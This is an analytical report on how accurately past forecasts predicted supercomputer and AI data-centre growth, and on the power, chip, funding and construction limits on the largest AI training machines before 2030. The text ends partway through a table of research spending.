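This now looks too early. At the record's recent growth of 1.45× a year, going from LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s to a zettaflop/s would take log(1,000 / 2.198) / log 1.45 ≈ 16.5 years, until the end of 2042. Starting from El Capitan's theoretical peak of 2.821 exaflop/s, which is closer to the researchers' definition, only brings the date forward to spring 2042. To reach a zettaflop/s by the end of 2035, the record would have to grow 1.90× a year, about as fast as the list grew before 2008.

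Supercomputer performance is already well behind the forecast. Going from Summit's 200 petaflop/s in mid-2018 to a zettaflop/s in mid-2035 would require steady growth of 1.65× a year. At that rate, a machine of about 11 exaflop/s would exist by mid-2026. El Capitan has about a quarter of that performance.

The power target is even harder to meet. A zettaflop/s on 100 MW requires 10 teraflop/s per watt, about 190 times LineShine's efficiency of about 0.052. According to Konyukhov and Moskovsky, the median efficiency of the machines near the top of the list rose 18.5-fold between 2013 and 2024, or 1.30× a year. At that rate, a 190-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

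At 8-bit precision, however, New Carlisle passed zettascale in March 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. That level takes about 505,000 H100e. Feldman expected something like this in 2018, when he argued that machine learning could take over so much of computing by 2035 that a milestone defined by 64-bit arithmetic would make little sense.

### The 2025 projection for AI supercomputers

In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2026 would have 500,000 H100e and need 600 MW. At the start of that month, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the record holder, with about 760,000 H100e. The two H100e figures are comparable only if both sources define the unit the same way.

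Pilz and colleagues calculated the H100e in their projection by dividing a machine's 16-bit speed by the H100's, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds for both. This makes little difference here because the H100 and the Nvidia chips that followed it are all twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a site that uses only these chips has the same number of H100e by either method. If Prometheus uses such chips, its 16-bit peak is about 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

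Power needs a larger correction, because the projected 600 MW includes cooling and other overhead, while Epoch AI's figure for Prometheus, 676 MW for 770,000 H100e, is IT power only. Epoch AI estimates total power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about a site. Those multipliers give Prometheus a total power of roughly 810 to 950 MW.

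Like the 2030 figures, those for June 2026 leave out three months of growth since March 2025. The table shows the projection both as published and with that growth included. The hardware cost of Prometheus is a rough estimate based on its IT power and Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt.

| | Published projection for June 2026 | With 15 months of growth | Prometheus |
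|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^20 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7.5 × 10^20 |
| H100e | 500,000 | 630,000 | 760,000 |
| Total power | 600 MW | 710 MW | 810–950 MW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $16 billion | about $20 billion |

The record was about 50% above the published projection and 20% above the corrected one. Power and cost were also higher by roughly similar proportions. Pilz and colleagues therefore seem to have been about right on computing per megawatt and per dollar, but to have underestimated how much computing companies would buy. Comparing the 600 MW directly with the 676 MW of IT power would have wrongly made the chips look much more efficient than expected.

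The growth rates for company machines would have given a more accurate projection than the TOP500's rate. Applied to Colossus's 200,000 H100e over 15 months, the two rates that Pilz and colleagues found for company machines, 2.7× and 3.0× a year, give 690,000 and 790,000 H100e. The TOP500's 1.45× a year gives only 320,000, less than half of what Meta built.

A projection's measured error depends on the date chosen, because the performance record rises in steps. By August 12, Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Growth of 2.5× a year from the original Colossus would have reached about 760,000 by then. In less than three months, the record had gone from 20% above that projection to nearly 50% above it.

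### When the gigawatt sites arrived

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of total power. These forecasts test the site-counting method rather than the trend line. The table compares them with Epoch AI's later records, converting IT power to total power with the same multipliers as above.

| Site | Predicted date for 1 GW | Later estimate of total power | Result |
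|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.09 GW in late March | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.32 GW by August 12 | 4–6 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.76–0.89 GW in November | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW in November | Not reached |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.15 GW on November 1 | About 4 months late |

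All five forecasts were too early. The last column is uncertain because Epoch AI's power estimates are often off by tens of percent, so Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta could actually be above 1 GW. But random errors in these estimates would also make some sites look early, and none did. This supports Epoch AI's view that delays are more likely than early openings.

The delays were short compared with the exascale miss. If capacity grows 2.5× a year, a four-month delay means the forecast for a given date was about 36% too high.

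Epoch AI did better on the size of the largest site. It correctly predicted that Colossus 2 would be the largest in 2026, and its capacity forecast was only about 5% below the estimate it made a year later, even though the site passed 1 GW months later than expected.

The forecasts from June 2026 have a mixed record so far. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach a million H100e on November 1, and *AI data centers updates* (2026), Epoch AI's log of changes to its database, shows that it did so on that day. New Carlisle was due to reach 820,000 H100e on June 21 but, according to the log, reached that level on October 19. Prometheus was due to reach a million on October 1 but had about 770,000 in late November.

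Forecasts for sites further from completion have moved more. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027; a year later, it expected this in the second quarter of 2028. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the final capacity of QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, because it now expected fewer of Nvidia's new Rubin chips there and more of the older B300. Cedar Rapids was expected to bring the record back inside the prediction interval in November 2027, so this cut weakens the case for a quick return to the trend.

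Estimates of existing sites also change. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the current capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100e to 53,000 after revising its view of which chips the site contained. The outcomes used to score these forecasts are therefore estimates too, so some scores could change.

### How large should forecast errors be?

A handful of forecasts can't show how reliable trend extrapolation is in general. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it on thousands of forecasts in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For every possible past date, they forecast later costs using only the data up to that date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts of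 up to 20 years ahead.

Their model is a random walk with drift. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, then

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. The same model works for computing speed, where μ is positive.

With a fitted straight line, an unusually good year is a temporary deviation and the next value should be back near the line, whereas in a random walk the gain is permanent and growth continues from the new level. A forecaster using a random walk therefore starts from the latest value, as Pilz and colleagues did. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

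The model also gives the size of the errors to expect. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each adds K² to the variance, so τ of them add K²τ. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ years multiplies that variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast extends as far ahead as its data go back, half of the variance comes from error in the estimated drift.

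In the tests, errors grew with τ roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explain this by adding autocorrelation, meaning that good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. The model fits well with enough autocorrelation, but they chose the amount to match the observed errors, and direct estimates from the individual technologies were lower. This makes the explanation less certain than the doubling itself, which is a solid finding.

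### A worked example

The number one systems on the TOP500 show how the formula works. Strohmaier and colleagues list the top score each November. It rose from 0.1245 teraflop/s in 1993 to 35.86 in 2002, which gives nine yearly changes, so m = 9. The average change in the natural logarithm was

μ = ln(35.86 / 0.1245) / 9 ≈ 0.63

This is growth of 1.88× a year. The yearly changes ranged from zero, in years when the top machine stayed the same, to a fivefold jump in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator became the fastest. Their standard deviation K was 0.54.

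Suppose someone had used these numbers in November 2002 to forecast the record in November 2015, 13 years ahead. The forecast would have been 35.86 × e^(0.63 × 13), or about 128 petaflop/s. The typical error would have been

0.54 × √(13 + 13²/9) ≈ 3.1

on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 21. One typical error in each direction gives a range from 6 petaflop/s to 2.7 exaflop/s. The real record was 33.9 petaflop/s, so the forecast was almost four times too high but well inside the range. The same calculation puts exascale in early 2019, close to the forecasts of 2007 and 2008.

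A range this wide isn't much use for planning, and in this case it's probably too wide. The formula assumes that shocks don't cancel out, but some of them do. A machine that takes the record by a large margin tends to hold it for a while, so a big jump is followed by years without growth.

We can make a similar rough estimate for AI supercomputers. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement on the logarithmic scale. For growth of 2.5× a year, this gives K ≈ 0.72. Pilz and colleagues had about six years of data, so the typical error would be a factor of 2.4 after 15 months and a factor of 9 after the five and a quarter years to June 2030.

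These numbers are speculative, because they take a relationship based on the costs of other technologies and apply it to the size of machines. But they suggest that an error of 20% after 15 months was better than anyone should have expected, and that it is little help in judging whether the 2030 projection will be off by a factor of two or ten.

### When the trend itself changes

The formula treats μ and K as constant. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and their data contain several clear examples. They argue that breaks aren't common or large enough to make forecasting useless. Their tests included the technologies whose trends broke, so the average errors they found already reflect the breaks. That is a good reason to trust the method across many technologies, but it is less reassuring for someone forecasting a single technology that is about to slow down.

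The last-placed system on the TOP500 shows why. Its growth was very steady until 2008, so suppose that K was only 0.1 (a guess, for illustration). With 15 years of data, the typical error of an 11-year forecast would be 0.1 × √(11 + 11²/15) ≈ 0.44, or a factor of about 1.5. But growth fell from 1.91× to 1.55× a year, which makes a tenfold difference over 11 years. On a log scale, the forecast would have missed by more than five times its typical error, which should almost never happen if the model is right.

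A longer record, such as 30 years of growth at the old rate, would have increased m and narrowed the range, but the range would still have been centered on the wrong growth rate. The error from a change in drift grows in proportion to the forecast horizon τ, while the error from random shocks grows only with the square root of τ, so a break matters more the further ahead one projects.

A forecast can allow for a break in the trend if it is based on whatever drives the improvement rather than on time alone. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecasts that tie a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. Across 51 products and technologies, these did about as well as forecasts based on time alone, because production usually grows at a steady rate and the two methods then give nearly the same answer. The answers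 differ when production speeds up or slows down, since a forecast based on time alone doesn't account for that change.

For AI supercomputers, the closest equivalent to production is spending. The data behind the 2030 projection include no period in which companies cut spending, so they can't show how much a cut would slow growth.

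## What could slow the growth before 2030?

The largest supercomputers can keep growing only if companies get enough electricity, chips and money, and build quickly enough to use them. Electricity is probably the tightest physical limit on a single site. Funding is harder to forecast because it depends on whether investors and lenders stay confident.

### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in August 2024, was an early attempt to measure these limits. The compute used for the largest training runs was growing about 4× a year. If that continued until 2030, the largest run would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

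| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. It mostly left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

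The delays and shortage of data in the last row would make a bigger computer less useful for a single training run, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building it. The delays arise because a model processes each batch of data one layer after another, and each step takes some minimum time, however many chips share the work. Developers can put more data in each batch, but beyond a certain size this helps less and less.

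### Electricity

The record for IT power at one site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records in September 2026 and found that they doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3× a year. Computing capacity at the largest site grew 3.3× a year, so computing per watt must have improved by about 1.4× a year. Pilz and colleagues found a similar rate for 2019 to 2025, 1.34× a year, almost all of it from more efficient chips. If efficiency improves at that rate, a machine whose speed grows 2.5× a year needs about 1.9× as much power each year.

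Epoch AI's 2024 forecast also included other power savings. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on chips that needed 27 MW. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW if nothing else changed. Epoch AI divided this by 4 for more efficient chips, by 2 for switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and by 3 for longer training, which gave about 6 GW. Developers can switch to 8-bit numbers only once, and most of the largest runs already use them.

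The 9 GW that the trend implies for the leading machine of 2030 is less than 1% of the United States' roughly 1,200 GW of generating capacity, but getting that much power to one place would be hard. Aluminum smelters, which are among the factories that use the most power, need about 1 GW at most. According to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a new transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant waits five years on average for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. A new long-distance line started now would probably not be ready by 2030.

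Companies can avoid some of this by generating power on site. A gas plant takes less than two years to build and costs about $900 per kilowatt without carbon capture. An H100 and its supporting equipment need 1.7 kilowatts, so the plant adds roughly $1,500 to the cost of a $30,000 chip. Epoch AI expected power to cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, even including fuel and carbon capture. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that Amazon and Meta are developing large gas plants next to their biggest data centers.

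Gas has its own bottlenecks, though. In 2024, the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, named pipelines as one. Buying power from existing plants is also difficult, because owners have already promised most of it to other customers. When Amazon tried to take 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid its share of the grid's costs. Countries could also put up new barriers to data centers in response to the growth in electricity use, according to a report cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

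The sites now under construction suggest that growth in power will slow. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's September data is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in May 2028. If the power record kept doubling every ten months from June 2026, it would reach about 4,700 MW by then. Reaching only 2,263 MW would mean doubling every 18 months, or growing 1.6× a year. With efficiency improving 1.34× to 1.4× a year, computing capacity would grow 2.1× to 2.2× a year. That is in line with the earlier site count, which uses the same database.

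Some announced sites are much larger. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, reported in August that SB Energy will build 8 GW in southern Ohio, with OpenAI as the only tenant. That would be close to the 9 GW projection if the company finished it by 2030. But developers of large sites often build less than they announce. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects developers to build half of the proposals above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that data centers will use 25% of the planned total. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open at less than full size.

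The total supply of power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed. The forecast started from 3 GW at North American AI data centers at the end of 2023 and assumed growth of about 47% a year, which would give 9.5 GW by the end of 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks worldwide have 20.4 GW, or roughly 14 to 17 GW without cooling and other overhead. Some of those sites are outside North America, but the database also misses about half of the world's AI computing. Multi-gigawatt supplies at a single site remain rare, however.

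### Chips

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× a year in 2023, but only about 2.5× a year from 2024 on. Growth was faster in 2023 because demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Nvidia met that demand with its new H100. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

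A slowdown in chip sales doesn't immediately limit the largest machine, because one site uses a small share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, the largest site had about 470,000 H100e, while chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The site therefore had about 2.4% of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts recent growth in the world total at 2.6× a year. If that rate continued and the largest site kept growing 3.3× a year, the site would have about 8% of the total at the end of 2030. One buyer could plausibly get that many chips, although other buyers' growth would have to slow.

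In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one company would need about 20 million H100e for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It assumed that a single company could get at most a fifth of the supply, so the worldwide supply would have to be about 100 million. If total sales grew 2.6× a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, they would pass 100 million in autumn 2027.

Whether the largest supercomputers can grow as fast as projected depends on three chip components, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon, with wiring much denser than a circuit board allows. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging, and only three companies make the memory.

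Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC expanded its capacity faster than the 2024 forecast allowed for. It could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected. That is growth of about 2.2× a year, compared with 1.3× to 2× in the forecast.

Memory became the bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. All three manufacturers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Those lines should eventually help.

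Advanced logic is easier to get in the short run. In 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into products such as phones and PCs, so AI companies can get more by outbidding the makers of those products. This will become harder as AI takes a larger share, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to be a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

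Growth in scientific supercomputers could also slow because chipmakers have less reason to improve 64-bit arithmetic when AI customers don't need it. In the talk *Zetta-what and Zetta-how*, Kaplan (2025), an engineer at the manufacturer HPE, said a 64-bit zettascale machine was at least 15 years away without a technical breakthrough. He also warned that machines fail more often as they get more processors.

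### Money

The hardware for the projected 2030 machine would cost about $200 billion. Pilz and colleagues add $90 billion for the buildings and power equipment, at $10 billion per gigawatt. The total of $290 billion is in line with today's costs. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.1 GW New Carlisle site cost $35 billion, which scales to $286 billion for 9 GW. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, a 9 GW site would cost $450 billion.

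No AI developer has that much cash to spare, so most of the money would have to come from investors and lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout it announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion.

Most of that debt, $34.5 billion, is for Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and the supplier Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Lenders on five data center projects provided another $15.2 billion, with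 Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case for this is fairly good, since lenders took on some of the risk without a guarantee, and Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose above $47 billion by May 2026. However, the guarantees would be weakest if demand for AI fell sharply, which is when lenders would need them most. Anthropic might struggle to pay just as used chips sold for less and Broadcom lost sales. Nvidia has taken on a similar risk in Ohio, where it will guarantee about $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments, according to The Signal.

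Epoch AI published its analysis in August, before AI shares fell. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Investors worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Later in November, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026).

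A fall in share prices doesn't stop construction that lenders have already agreed to fund. It matters more for sites due to open in 2029 or 2030, most of which still need financing. The largest cloud companies are also less able to pay for these sites themselves. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five of them was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

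Even with willing lenders, spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. By Epoch AI's estimate, annual investment in AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. Four more years at that rate would bring annual investment to over $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI argues that such growth would be feasible only if AI started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

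AI developers can increase their computing faster than the world total grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their computing can't grow much faster than the world total.

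*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, considers it feasible for current trends to continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Funding limits could take longer to affect a single record-setting site. Its $290 billion cost would be less than a third of one year's spending at the 2026 level, and its owner could spread the payments over several years. The money may well exist, but a company would have to prefer one enormous site to several smaller ones.

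### Construction

Buildings go up quickly. In Epoch AI's late-2025 data, sites take 1 to 3.6 years to get from the first sign of land clearing or building work to 1 GW of total power. Some of those times were forecasts, and the five sites checked earlier all ran late, so the real range is probably somewhat longer. Colossus 2 was near the fast end. Epoch AI's first record of it is from February 2025, when nothing was running yet, and the site had passed 1 GW by August 2026.

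At these speeds, a company could start building a site between late 2026 and mid-2029 and have 1 GW running by mid-2030. Construction alone is therefore unlikely to stop the growth before 2030, although a site of several gigawatts would take longer unless builders worked on many buildings at once.

Building at several sites in parallel can also save time. Several developers are building the five projects for Anthropic, which range from 168 to 430 MW of IT power. Epoch AI points out that each developer brings assets that take a long time to get, such as permits and a large power connection. None of these sites will set a record on its own, but together they will have 1.43 GW, more than any one site in November 2026.

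### Training across several sites

Smaller sites can replace one large site only if developers can use them together. Training can be split between sites because each site can hold a copy of the model and process its own part of a batch of data. Each site then calculates how the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) should change. The sites exchange and combine these changes, update their copies and start the next batch.

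The exchange adds time in two ways. The first is delay, since signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. In Epoch AI's 2024 example, an 11,000 km fiber loop connects data centers across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each exchange needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore has time for at most about 240 million updates. If each update used 60 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), the run could reach about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the size of the forecast run.

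Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is the tighter limit. Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, with B tokens per update. Each exchange sends about 16N bits, because every parameter needs 8 bits and the data makes two trips. If the run lasts T seconds, the bandwidth is W bits per second and the exchanges take up the whole run, then

T = (D/B) × 16N/W

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, a common approximation. Solving the equation above for ND and multiplying by 6 gives the largest possible run:

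C = (3/8) × T × B × W

The model's size cancels out, so the limit depends only on the length of the run, the batch size and the bandwidth. A single network switch from 2024 could carry 51.2 terabits per second. With that bandwidth, a 300-day run and a batch size of 60 million tokens, the limit is about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's result.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need links carrying at least 340 terabits per second or so, and at that speed the chips might sit idle during each exchange. Keeping the exchanges to a tenth of the run would take ten times as much, or 3.4 petabits per second. Epoch AI expected 4 to 20 petabits per second to be achievable by 2030, using faster switches and many of them on each link, at a low cost compared with the chips.

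The batch size is the weakest part of the calculation. The figure of 60 million tokens comes from speculation about GPT-4, and very large batches make training less efficient. If developers could use only 6 million tokens per update, they would need ten times the bandwidth.

Developers have already trained some leading models this way. Pilz and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly used several AI supercomputers each. But it isn't clear how far apart Google's sites were, and when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, the largest AI data center in the world had less than 300 MW of IT power. These runs show that the method works for frontier models, but no one has publicly demonstrated it with several gigawatts spread across a continent.

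### Why a company's total matters more

If developers can combine sites, the size of the largest machine is a weaker guide to who can train the largest model. The gap between the largest site and a leading company's total computing power is already large. The table compares the largest site at the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's rough estimates of the computing power that the leading companies could use or owned.

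| End of 2025 | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Largest single site (New Carlisle) | 470,000 |
| xAI, all sites | 600,000–700,000 |
| Anthropic, all sites | 1 million or more |
| OpenAI, all sites | 1.7 million |
| Google, all chips owned | about 5 million |

OpenAI had more than three times the capacity of the world's largest site without owning a record-setting data center. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which would exceed the 9 GW projected for the largest single machine in 2030.

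The owner of a large site may not be its main user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 but agreed in 2026 to rent all of it, and part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic. A ranking of sites by owner would credit SpaceXAI with computing power that a competitor uses.

Company totals also overstate the computing available for one training run, because no company can devote all its chips to it. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as recommendations. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that a developer could put as much as 80% of its capacity into a single large run. Epoch AI later estimated that AI's power demand is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. If OpenAI's capacity followed that split at the end of 2025, the company would have had about 570,000 H100e for training, only about 20% more than New Carlisle.

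## How large an AI training run does a given machine allow?

The size of a training run depends on the machine's speed, how much of that speed the run achieves and how long the run lasts. A machine with a peak speed of P FLOP/s and a utilization of U does P × U useful operations per second. After T seconds, the training compute C is

C = P × U × T

A machine of one million H100e, about two-thirds the size of Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026, has an 8-bit peak of 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, it does 7.9 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it comes to about 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 340 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

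The machine projected for June 2030 has a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. With the same utilization and duration, it could do a training run of about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would take it about 290 days at 16 bits.

### Precision, utilization and time

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The table varies them for the machine with one million H100e.

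| Precision | Utilization | Duration | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40% | 100 days | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 100 days | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit | 10% | 100 days | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 30 days | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 262 days | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| 16-bit | 10% | 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The largest of these runs is 70 times the smallest, on the same hardware.

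On most of today's AI chips, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the training compute if utilization stays the same. The gain may be larger on newer chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov estimates a 4.4-fold gain for Nvidia's Rubin. But lower-precision operations are less exact, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, doesn't adjust for this, so two runs with the same total compute may not be equally useful.

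The 40% utilization is the average that Pilz and colleagues assumed for large training runs. This is reasonable for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But it is too high for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. The model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

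*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning (1% to 10% in its appendix). The pretraining range is lower than usual because the paper assumes the companies used H800 chips, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections.

Reinforcement learning can therefore take a much larger share of a run's time than of its FLOP. If reinforcement learning does half of a run's FLOP at 10% utilization and pretraining does the other half at 40%, reinforcement learning takes 80% of the time and average utilization is 16%. The machine with one million H100e would then do 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days instead of 6.8 × 10^27.

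### How long should a run last?

Developers can also get more out of a machine by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. Beyond a certain length, though, it's better to delay a run than to start it now, because chips and training methods keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve 1.35× a year in performance per dollar and training methods improve 3× a year, for a combined 4.05× a year.

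Suppose a developer needs a finished model by a certain date and has to choose the chips and methods at the start. A run lasting T years must begin T years before that date, when each day of training achieves less by a factor of 4.05^T. The value of the whole run is therefore proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, or about 0.715 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI also estimates 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting longer at the recent rate, they will reach 8.6 months around May 2027.

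The calculation leaves out growing budgets, which would favor shorter runs because a developer who waits can afford more chips. Epoch AI thinks this effect is limited, since developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can keep growing at its old rate only if developers add chips faster than before.

### Machines and runs since 2019

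Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grew 4.2× a year from 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Bigger machines account for most of the 4.2× growth. The fastest company machines grew 3.0× a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 for longer runs gives 4.2.

Pilz and colleagues also compared the machines with the runs directly. They rearranged the formula to P = C / (U × T), which gives the peak speed each run needed. Where they didn't know a run's duration, they estimated it from the trend. They then subtracted the duration from the model's release date to find which machines existed when training began.

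From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machine consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest known run needed. In principle, its owner could have done a run about ten times as large. The speed needed grew 3.4× a year and the speed available grew 3.0× a year, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Today's machines can repeat older training runs quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month at 16-bit precision. GPT-4's own run took 90 to 100 days. With the site's 370,000 H100e and 40% utilization, the formula gives 19 runs a month, and just under 50% utilization would give Lee's 23. Colossus 2, at its late November 2026 size and 40% utilization, could do about 75 a month.

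### Why one run doesn't get the whole machine

The largest competing use is research. Before a developer commits to a long run, it tests many ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before they spend heavily on one run.

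Denain and Wu estimated what share of each company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D) went to final runs, the ones that produce released models. They estimated the cost of those runs by using the formula to calculate chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

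| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
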